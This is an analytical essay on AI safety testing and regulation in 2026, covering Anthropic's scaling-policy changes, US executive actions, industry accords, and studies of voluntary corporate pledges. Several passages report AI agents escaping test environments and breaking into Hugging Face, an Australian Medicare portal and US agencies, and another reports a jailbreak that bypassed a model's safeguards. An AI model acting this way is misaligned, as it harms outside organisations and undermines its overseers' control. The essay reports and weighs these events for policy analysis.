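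Anthropic also judged that governments had not acted as hoped. Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little support at the federal level in the United States. Better measurement might have reduced the ambiguity, but it is far from clear that it would have changed the politics.

The tests worked reasonably well at getting Anthropic to protect its own models, but badly at warning the public. Society doesn't get that warning when a company quietly adds filters, so this weakens part of the argument that safety tests prepare society for risk.

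### How the pledge to pause disappeared

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop.

The next safeguards were likely to be extremely hard to build. Anthropic expected its most capable future models to need protection against theft by the best-resourced governments. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to meet the requirements in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

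He also thinks the pledge was distorting the company's judgement of risk, because crossing a threshold could mean stopping work. Under the old policy, he says, each risk report would have had to argue either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. Critics of voluntary testing had long suspected this problem, and he describes it as an insider.

Anthropic decided that filling in ASL-4 and ASL-5 with requirements that were easy to meet would defeat the purpose of its policy, so it divided the policy in two instead. One part sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer promises to do alone.

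Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a minor revision from April, describes two situations in which the company still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that doubles the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
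- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. It will then delay as needed until it matches them.

Neither situation is likely to come up often. Several companies are close to the front, so clear evidence of a lead would be rare, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the decision to the company.

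Anthropic now relies on publication for much of what the pledge was supposed to achieve. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and publicly grade itself against them. If it thinks the risk from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

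Reports can restrain a company somewhat. Karnofsky recalls that when staff wanted to loosen a safeguard, they were reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next public update. But this pressure depends on someone outside the company reading the update and objecting. If readers take a long report as a sign that everything is under control, as they would if the reassurance argument is right, the new policy will restrain Anthropic less than the old one did.

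Anthropic had changed other parts of the policy before it changed the pledge, according to the policy's own list of changes. In 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company gives reasons for each change, arguing, for example, that terrorists are more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one. Over the same period it also added thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes. Even so, a threshold gives less warning if the company can redefine it as its models get close to it.

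### The critics and Karnofsky

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. One recalls employees telling them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Others say people relied on the pledge when choosing careers. They expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the condition that gave the policy its purpose.

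Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of his. He wanted the policies to push companies to work on safeguards, give future regulation something to build on, and improve public understanding of the risks. METR's original description of the idea, which he helped develop, allowed companies to include escape clauses. He has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He does wish the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

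The critics read the text of the old policy more accurately, though he may well be right about his own intentions. Readers were entitled to take the policy literally, and Anthropic itself now describes it as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

A more general complaint is that a promise doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it whenever it likes. Karnofsky says that rewriting this one was slow and difficult. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants some friction in the process, but less than there was. The delay shows that the old policy had some force inside the company. It doesn't answer the complaint, because the company still weakened the commitment, which had not yet stopped a model.

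Some critics wanted Anthropic to pause alone, as a credible signal of danger that might prompt governments to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the current climate this would make the company look alarmist, and that some competitors would see it as an opportunity. He adds that a company is more persuasive when it calls for a joint slowdown while it is winning. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

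This argument is hard to test because no leading company has tried a long pause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down for weeks and cancelled a release, which some people would have thought unrealistic a year earlier. That doesn't settle the argument, because Karnofsky was talking about pauses that might last for years.

The critics also object that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't influence. They say that if competition is forcing a safety-minded company to drop its safeguards, the company should tell everyone so as loudly as it can. Karnofsky agrees that companies can't be left to handle this themselves, but critics noticed that he said so in only one sentence, deep inside a long post. He says he is sad that there is so little interest in regulation he would consider sufficient. He also thinks the change accurately shows regulators that companies won't take the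 most burdensome precautions alone. Some critics point out that the people making these arguments could become very rich if Anthropic keeps up with its competitors, which is a good reason to scrutinise the arguments but doesn't refute them.

One objection is that a company that replaces a firm commitment in its safety framework with a statement of intent also weakens its legal duty, because California and New York require large developers to write such frameworks and follow them. Karnofsky had said that no law came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. A critic answered that under the European code, developers are already supposed to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Both claims can be true, because under the code the developer largely decides what is acceptable.

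### Has an outside evaluator ever stopped a release?

OpenAI's own tests helped delay GPT-6 Astra and led the company to restrict that model's cyber abilities and cancel GPT-6.1. Critics of safety testing have claimed that, as far as they know, no external evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model. The same claim about all evaluations, including developers' own, would now be false.

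Whether external tests have constrained AI models depends on what counts as a constraint. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, which made the product harder to misuse, so external tests have had some effect. But the product stayed on the market and the repairs took one business day, which isn't what most people mean by constraining a model.

Astra is the closest case to a counterexample, but a weak one. OpenAI had already decided to pause some work on the model because of internal results when it announced in August that it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Irregular, a security company that later tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones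 and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the definition of Critical concerns hardened targets. Irregular's tests alone would have given OpenAI a weaker case for the restrictions it imposed.

None of the decisions described here shows an outside evaluator's finding stopping a release that the developer wanted to make. Outside tests may still make a company more confident in a decision it was already leaning towards, or discourage it from submitting a model that would embarrass it. An outside result could also have delayed a model without the public hearing about it, since companies don't announce every launch they postpone.

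Outsiders usually get only days with a model, shortly before launch, when a delay is most expensive. They also can't decide whether it launches. Anthropic's new policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the model goes ahead, and they don't have to wait for the review.

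Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, Asianet Newsable reports.

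## How have test results been used in arguments over AI law?

Governments, unlike outside evaluators, can stop a release. In three episodes in 2026, officials and companies in the United States used test results, or ignored them, in arguments over AI law. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity risks, and the White House became interested in vetting models. Over the summer, models under test broke into real organisations, and companies and members of Congress called for mandatory rules. In September, six technology companies promised to control and audit their own models, and no regulation followed.

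Other factors also influenced policy each time, so the fact that a policy followed a test result proves little about whether the result caused it. It helps to look at the reasons people gave and whether the policy addresses what the test found. For example, an alarming hacking result might well lead a government to write an order about hacking, but it would give the government no particular reason to write one about deepfakes.

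### Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the AI safety frameworks it had inherited, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order against state AI regulation. On 4 May 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order on vetting new models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes the plan, in which a working group of officials and industry executives would develop options for giving the government early access to new models. One option put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews, though a bad review would not necessarily block a release.

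Anthropic had recently decided to withhold Mythos Preview. The plan's timing suggests a connection, and so does its subject, since the proposed reviewers deal with hacking and espionage. But Hatheway, who discusses the two events together, quotes no official citing Anthropic's findings as the reason for the plan. She guesses that public concern had finally reached the government.

If Mythos Preview did influence the plan, its test scores may have mattered less than Anthropic's response to them. An official who would never read a table of hacking results can understand that a company built a product and declined to sell it, which few system cards report.

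On 5 May CAISI, the government's own testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI later that month, but Trump called it off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him on 21 May as unwilling to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". The consultancy EY reports that White House officials and industry had raised concerns about innovation. Trump signed an order on 2 June, after these objections had delayed it by 12 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the abandoned draft as nearly identical to the one he signed.

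The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Other sections set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks defend themselves. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

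The order mentions neither Mythos Preview nor any test result, only "advanced AI capabilities" and "new national security considerations". Still, the policy fits the finding, since nearly all of it concerns hacking. None of it concerns biological weapons or deceptive models, although developers had published worrying results on both. General unease about AI would probably have produced a broader policy. Mythos Preview therefore seems likely to have contributed, but nobody has shown that it was decisive, and an administration worried about foreign hackers might have written a similar order anyway.

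The order doesn't fit the reassurance argument well. The people who delayed it in May were worried about innovation and America's lead, and none of them is on record saying that the companies' own tests had dealt with the danger. The voluntary framework may still have let the administration look active without regulating, and Hatheway objects that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight. She wants a network of independent institutes to test models, partly because this would build confidence in AI, which many people distrust, whereas the reassurance argument treats that increase in confidence as the danger.

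The voluntary order gave the government a test to develop and an agency to run it, and legislators have since borrowed from both. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, two members of the House introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make NSA review compulsory and set a 30-day evaluation period, which could be extended. If it passed, the order would have served as a model for the law, which would broadly fit the argument that safety tests prepare society for risk. The bill has so far only gone to committee.

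### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that said it did not create a licensing requirement, his government forced Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying.

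The US government apparently did not base its order to suspend access to Fable 5 on published test results. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says Amazon reportedly shared a report with the administration about a bypass that gave access to Mythos 5, and that this raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. The accounts name different models, but they could describe the same flaw if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, as their 5.1 successors are.

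A test result does seem to have led to the suspension, but it was a private report of a hole in the safeguards and didn't involve a capability threshold. Anthropic had announced more favourable results. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. According to Anthropic, the safeguards had proved substantially more effective than those on any earlier model, and no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The suspension happened despite these results, which suggests that clean results don't reliably reassure officials.

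Anthropic complied but objected. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company's claim that the flaws the model had found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had just lost its best products, so it had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but outsiders could check its claim about other models.

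Earlier published results may have led officials to take a bypass more seriously. Bypassing a model's safeguards is alarming only if the model is dangerous without them, and Anthropic had itself written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, no public statement shows that anyone reasoned this way. Bad relations may instead have made officials quicker to act, since the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

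The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the company began restoring access the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive also shows that the government could already stop a model without an AI law or an agreed test. But the government had no public standard for when to do so, and a company in Anthropic's position could not tell in advance which flaw would get a product stopped or what repair would get it restored. People who want better evaluations can reasonably cite this case, because an alarmed government will use whatever powers it has, whether or not anyone has worked out a sensible standard for using them.

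### The break-ins of the summer

In July, while OpenAI was testing a group of its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of September's events by the law firm Fladgate, records that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all later confirmed that models had got out of their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies a few days later.

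OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI's proposed requirements, including common testing protocols, independent assessment and incident reporting. Some of them closely fit the break-ins. They would make companies monitor their models for misalignment, give prompt written notice when a model got round security controls, and pass alignment evaluations before deployment. A company responding only to a hacking score would have had less reason to ask for these, because the score measures what a model can do when told to, and the agents at Hugging Face had done something nobody wanted.

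In a mid-September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face incident among his reasons for slowing the development of AI, along with the risk from swarms of misaligned agents and the beginnings of AI that improves itself. He proposed permanent access for third-party evaluators, common standards among companies and cooperation between governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

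By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model in narrow circumstances, and a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already before the House. The American AI Security Act followed in November. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that voluntary testing could not substitute for national security oversight, and that outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He knew about the voluntary tests and still wanted a law, partly because of what he thought the tests couldn't do. He is only one congressman, but if the reassurance argument is right, legislators who know about the tests should tend not to want a law.

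The break-ins were only part of the reason for these proposals, some of which were already under way. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, noted in early June that a bipartisan draft of a federal AI framework was already circulating. Anthropic says its bill follows proposals it had published earlier in the year. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or weapons, which is closer to the June order than to a response to agents that escape from tests. The break-ins made security a hot topic, as CNA puts it, and gave existing proposals a better chance of being considered.

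Companies also had their own reasons for seeking regulation. Stanciuc remarks that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Amodei's plan included a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Anthropic's bill would override certain state laws and prevent any department other than Commerce from suspending a model. The company may have wanted that limit because of what happened in June.

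Proposals made with these motives can still be good. The break-ins are also still relevant, because a company that has wanted protection from its competitors for years may need an event that makes its proposal sound urgent.

### A score compared with an incident

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, but people arguing over AI law that autumn mostly talked about the break-ins. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, for example, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, explained his doubts about self-policing by pointing to the hacking disclosures. He said the consequences would grow as models improved.

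Lawmakers have good reasons to give an incident more weight than a test score. A score shows that a model could do something under conditions that somebody has to explain, and the developer usually presents it alongside the safeguards meant to address that capability. An incident has a victim outside the company who can complain in public, and lawmakers can see that it happened without trusting anyone's measurements.

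A New York Times report, as summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), suggests that safety warnings had little effect even inside OpenAI. Executives reportedly brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the company had warnings in time but acted firmly only after its agents had broken into someone else's systems. That would weaken the argument that safety tests prepare society for risk, which depends on people responding to warnings before harm occurs.

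The Hugging Face incident is unusual evidence because it arose from a test but was not a test result. Supporters of testing can argue that the evaluation exposed a real tendency in the agents, though it was hardly an early warning, since an outside company had already been harmed. Critics can argue that the break-in did more to advance regulation than years of careful test scores. That would not show that the scores had been holding regulation back, because a break-in would get more attention than a report of weak security even if the report reassured nobody.

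Australia gives some idea of how an incident can affect AI law where the politics are different. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November, 48 days after Albanese's disclosure, his government said it would legislate mandatory protections and create a regulator to enforce them. The same day, it released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare intrusion and called OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion inadequate. The government presented the new rules as part of a wider AI agenda, so it may already have been planning some of them. It has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds that would decide which companies the rules cover.

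OpenAI's agents had reached government systems in the United States too, and the US government responded with a voluntary agreement. Evidently a real incident isn't enough to bring about binding law either. A government that sees AI mainly as a risk imported from abroad gives up fairly little by regulating it, while Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

An offer of voluntary access followed a finding about Mythos Preview, while demands for compulsory rules came after the break-ins. The kind of evidence probably doesn't fully explain the difference. By September the models were more capable, more companies had admitted to problems, and officials had had four more months to become worried.

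### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. The accord has four layers of controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

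The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. AP adds that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to. The accord therefore presented existing voluntary testing as national policy.

The accord between Trump and industry leaders doesn't mention any particular test result. The break-ins do seem to have influenced it, since the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Fladgate claims that OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra prompted the meeting, which would be a remarkable case of an alignment evaluation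 influencing the White House. But OpenAI announced the cancellation on 28 September, and it seems unlikely that this alone brought more than a dozen busy industry leaders to lunch with the president the next day.

The accord was partly meant to reassure the public. AP describes the meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about AI. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei was more cautious, calling the accord "a start" and telling reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion. These statements show what several participants hoped the accord would do, but not whether it made the public feel safer.

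The accord could have replaced a law only if a law had been likely without it. AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the morning of the signing, before he met the executives, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He had recently told the United Nations that safety warnings were a "hoax". Congress was divided, the industry was lobbying it heavily, and the midterm elections were weeks away. The article does not seem to mention anyone who was about to regulate and changed their mind because companies had agreed to test their models.

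The reassurance argument is hardest to test where a law is least likely, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a federal AI law had a 5% chance of passing within a year, and the accord might have halved that chance. The probability of a year without a law would be 97.5% if the accord had that effect and 95% if it had none, so someone who saw no law after a year would learn almost nothing about which was true. If the chance had been 60% to start with, the two probabilities would be 70% and 40%, and a year without a law would be some evidence that the accord had got in the way.

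The accord might still do harm later, for example if a different Congress became interested and companies told it that a system was already in place. But the accord also leaves room for later legislation, as it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Voluntary promises have led to more formal action before. Leading AI companies made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and the executive order Biden signed that autumn built on them, according to The White House (2024). But an executive order is not a statute, and the next administration dismantled much of what Biden had set up.

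So far, signing the accord hasn't stopped companies from asking for a law. On 16 October, less than three weeks after Amodei signed, Politico reported that Anthropic had approached Congress. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it. Three of the six governments, France, Finland and the Netherlands, are already subject to the European Union's AI Act, so a voluntary pledge can coexist with a binding law. The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call, nor did Google or Meta.

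### A standards body run by the companies

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch an industry standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice. Its founders were still debating whether it should also run tests itself, because some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources to test the most advanced models thoroughly.

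Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the process stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry before it would get involved.

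On this account, the companies turned to self-regulation after government oversight had failed, so self-regulation didn't crowd it out. Rival executives with their own view of how much regulation AI needs had blocked the government's role. Their view partly resembles the reassurance argument, because Zuckerberg and Huang both stress that each company can take responsibility for the safety of its own products. If many officials found this persuasive, the existence of company testing may have helped to defeat the draft order, but the reports don't show whether they did.

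The proposed AI authority is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, but as proposed it would be weaker. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, and a firm that deals with the public generally has to join. The AI authority would have no regulator above it, and a company could avoid a strict standard by not joining. Nobody has said how the authority would enforce its standards, and early plans leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments.

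People on both sides of the argument over testing can cite The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. It reports that the three companies discussing a new industry body considered Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as scientific advisers. Skills built up through voluntary testing might therefore shape the industry's first common standards. But one person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to outside worries about risk by founding a new organisation. The article also reports that the companies were discussing the body before Amodei called for coordination in his essay.

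### Which cases count for what

The June suspension is the clearest evidence against the reassurance argument, at least for officials. The government had taken part in the testing and the announced results were good, but it still suspended the models. The evidence would be stronger if the administration had not already been on bad terms with Anthropic, because friendly officials might have given the same results more weight.

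The order of 2 June also counts slightly against it. A worrying finding probably helped to move a government that disliked regulation towards testing models itself, and a bill has since built on that. But this gives the preparation argument limited support, because the administration went only as far as developers were willing to go, and in several cases developers had already gone that far.

The break-ins show that published test scores had not made lawmakers or AI companies too comfortable to respond to a serious incident, even though companies had been publishing system cards for years by the summer of 2026. They can't show whether scores have a weaker calming effect, because people were reacting to a real event. Congress might have acted on AI earlier, or gone further after the break-ins, if it had never heard of voluntary testing.

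Only the accord seems to fit the argument that tests reassure the public. It offered testing as the answer to public fear in a year when demand for a law was growing, and some signatories said it should make Americans more confident. But it can't show whether testing weakened support for a law, because the president had ruled out regulation before he had an alternative. A member of Congress who had backed a bill and then dropped it, citing the accord, would be stronger evidence. No such case has been reported, but Congress was away campaigning for most of the six weeks after the accord, so there was little opportunity for one.

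## Do voluntary safety efforts reduce public support for regulation?

Nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment on whether a developer's published safety tests reduce public support for regulation. Researchers have run similar experiments on insecticides, plastic waste and cars. Their findings conflict on whether voluntary efforts reduce support for regulation, but the later and more realistic studies found at most a small effect on the general public.

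### Insecticides and a whole industry

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can use modest voluntary rules to head off strict laws. In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that a company does somewhat more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians will think that it is solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

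The researchers told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. Relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter laws. One of these laws was a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees.

The effect depended on how many companies joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they had seen it only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. In the published abstract, they wrote that the effect was greatest when every company joined, which leaves room for a weaker effect when some stay out. Both versions are plausible, because people still have good reason to want a law if only one company in ten cleans up.

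### Coca-Cola, Walmart and a replication

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments using real companies and the kinds of law that legislators were debating. (ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", a label for companies' voluntary efforts in these areas.) They registered their plans in advance and recruited more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the US population. They summarised the work on a Harvard Law School forum in 2023.

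In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste and others didn't. Some in each group also learned that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle-deposit bill, and some that it opposed one. (The company had done both, in different places.) The pledges made people see Coca-Cola as more moral and credible. But they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill, and didn't make the company noticeably better at persuading people to support or oppose it.

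The researchers designed the second experiment to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views on them, and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. Participants read material from Walmart about its efforts to protect bees, along with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel free to oppose it, and then gave their views on a ban on lawn and garden use, a complete ban and a labelling rule.

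Reading about Walmart's efforts slightly raised support for regulation. The groups differed by about 3 points out of 100, or one-seventh of a standard deviation, and by about 5 points when the researchers compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. The reading seems to have had two opposite effects. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to believe that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with more support.

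Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment in which a whole industry takes part, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, which tests whether they took in the information they were given, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result.

### Which result deserves more weight

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Malhotra and colleagues never claimed that a promise by a single company, such as Coca-Cola or Walmart, does much to reduce public support for regulation. Only the replication, which covers a whole industry, tests the same thing as the original study.

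The replication also compared each participant's answers with and without the information. The null result probably isn't due to people sticking to an opinion they had just given, because this kind of comparison produced the larger difference in the Walmart experiment.

The reassurance argument is about what happens when companies publish news of their safety efforts, and most people never open a system card. The full sample is therefore the better guide to the total effect on the public, because it includes people who didn't absorb the news that an industry is regulating itself. The results for only those who passed the check are more useful for learning how people respond once they have taken in that news.

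For the general public, I would give the later study more weight. It found no large effect despite a determined search, and it used promises that companies had actually made. The average drop of two points is also small, but it could mean either that everybody became slightly less enthusiastic or that one person in 25 dropped by 50 points and changed sides. The second possibility would matter more in a close vote.

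However, the later study's participants were members of the public, whereas Malhotra and colleagues also found crowding out among activists and officials. Those results have had no comparable replication. They matter because activists organise much of the pressure on legislators, and officials have to respond to it. A voluntary programme could weaken the push for a law without changing public opinion if campaign organisers turned to other issues.

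### Accusing companies of greenwashing

If voluntary efforts reassure people, exposing their weaknesses might restore demand for regulation. Kolcava (2022) tested this in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, using a sample of 2,112 people representative of Swiss voters. Half the experiment was about retailers' plastic waste and the other half was about car importers' greenhouse gas emissions.

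A control group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read that the companies saw themselves as pioneers, were already cutting their environmental impact and would soon have substantial results. A third read the same claims, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of exaggerating to protect their profits. The survey hid the "next" button for 15 or 20 seconds to encourage people to read each text. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

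The accusation made people more skeptical of the companies but barely changed their support for laws. Compared with the control group, people who read it rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective, or about 0.41 standard deviations. They were also more likely, by 0.48 points, to say that protecting the environment was not in the companies' economic interest. Their support for mandatory public reports and for direct regulation did not differ significantly from the control group's. Their support for mandatory reports was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

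Reading only the companies' claims had no significant effect on Swiss participants' support for regulation. The claims led participants to rate the companies' efforts as stronger, but not to think the measures were more effective.

Kolcava suggests that many people already had settled views. Support for regulating disposable products was already high, averaging 5.1 out of 7 in the control group, so an accusation had less room to raise it. For cars, the control group averaged below 4, and the accusation raised support for mandatory reports by 0.27 points compared with the companies' claims alone.

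The effect also differed between groups. Among people on the political left and those who cared most about the environment, support for government intervention tended to fall after they read the companies' claims. On the right it tended to rise, though not significantly. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which commitments by individual companies moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. Kolcava's subgroup comparisons were exploratory, so they are weak evidence. But if the pattern held for AI, voluntary tests would most reassure the people who were most worried, who are also the most likely to write to a legislator.

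These results give little support to the idea that company promises reassure people and so lead them to oppose regulation. They also suggest that exposing safety-washing is unlikely to cause a surge in demand for regulation. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a better way to hold companies to account than broad shifts in opinion.

### Experiments on AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured trust rather than support for laws. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho gave people short descriptions of AI companies and found that transparency and public communication increased trust in those companies. Survey experiments also suggest that people think better of firms that have their AI audited, especially by outsiders.

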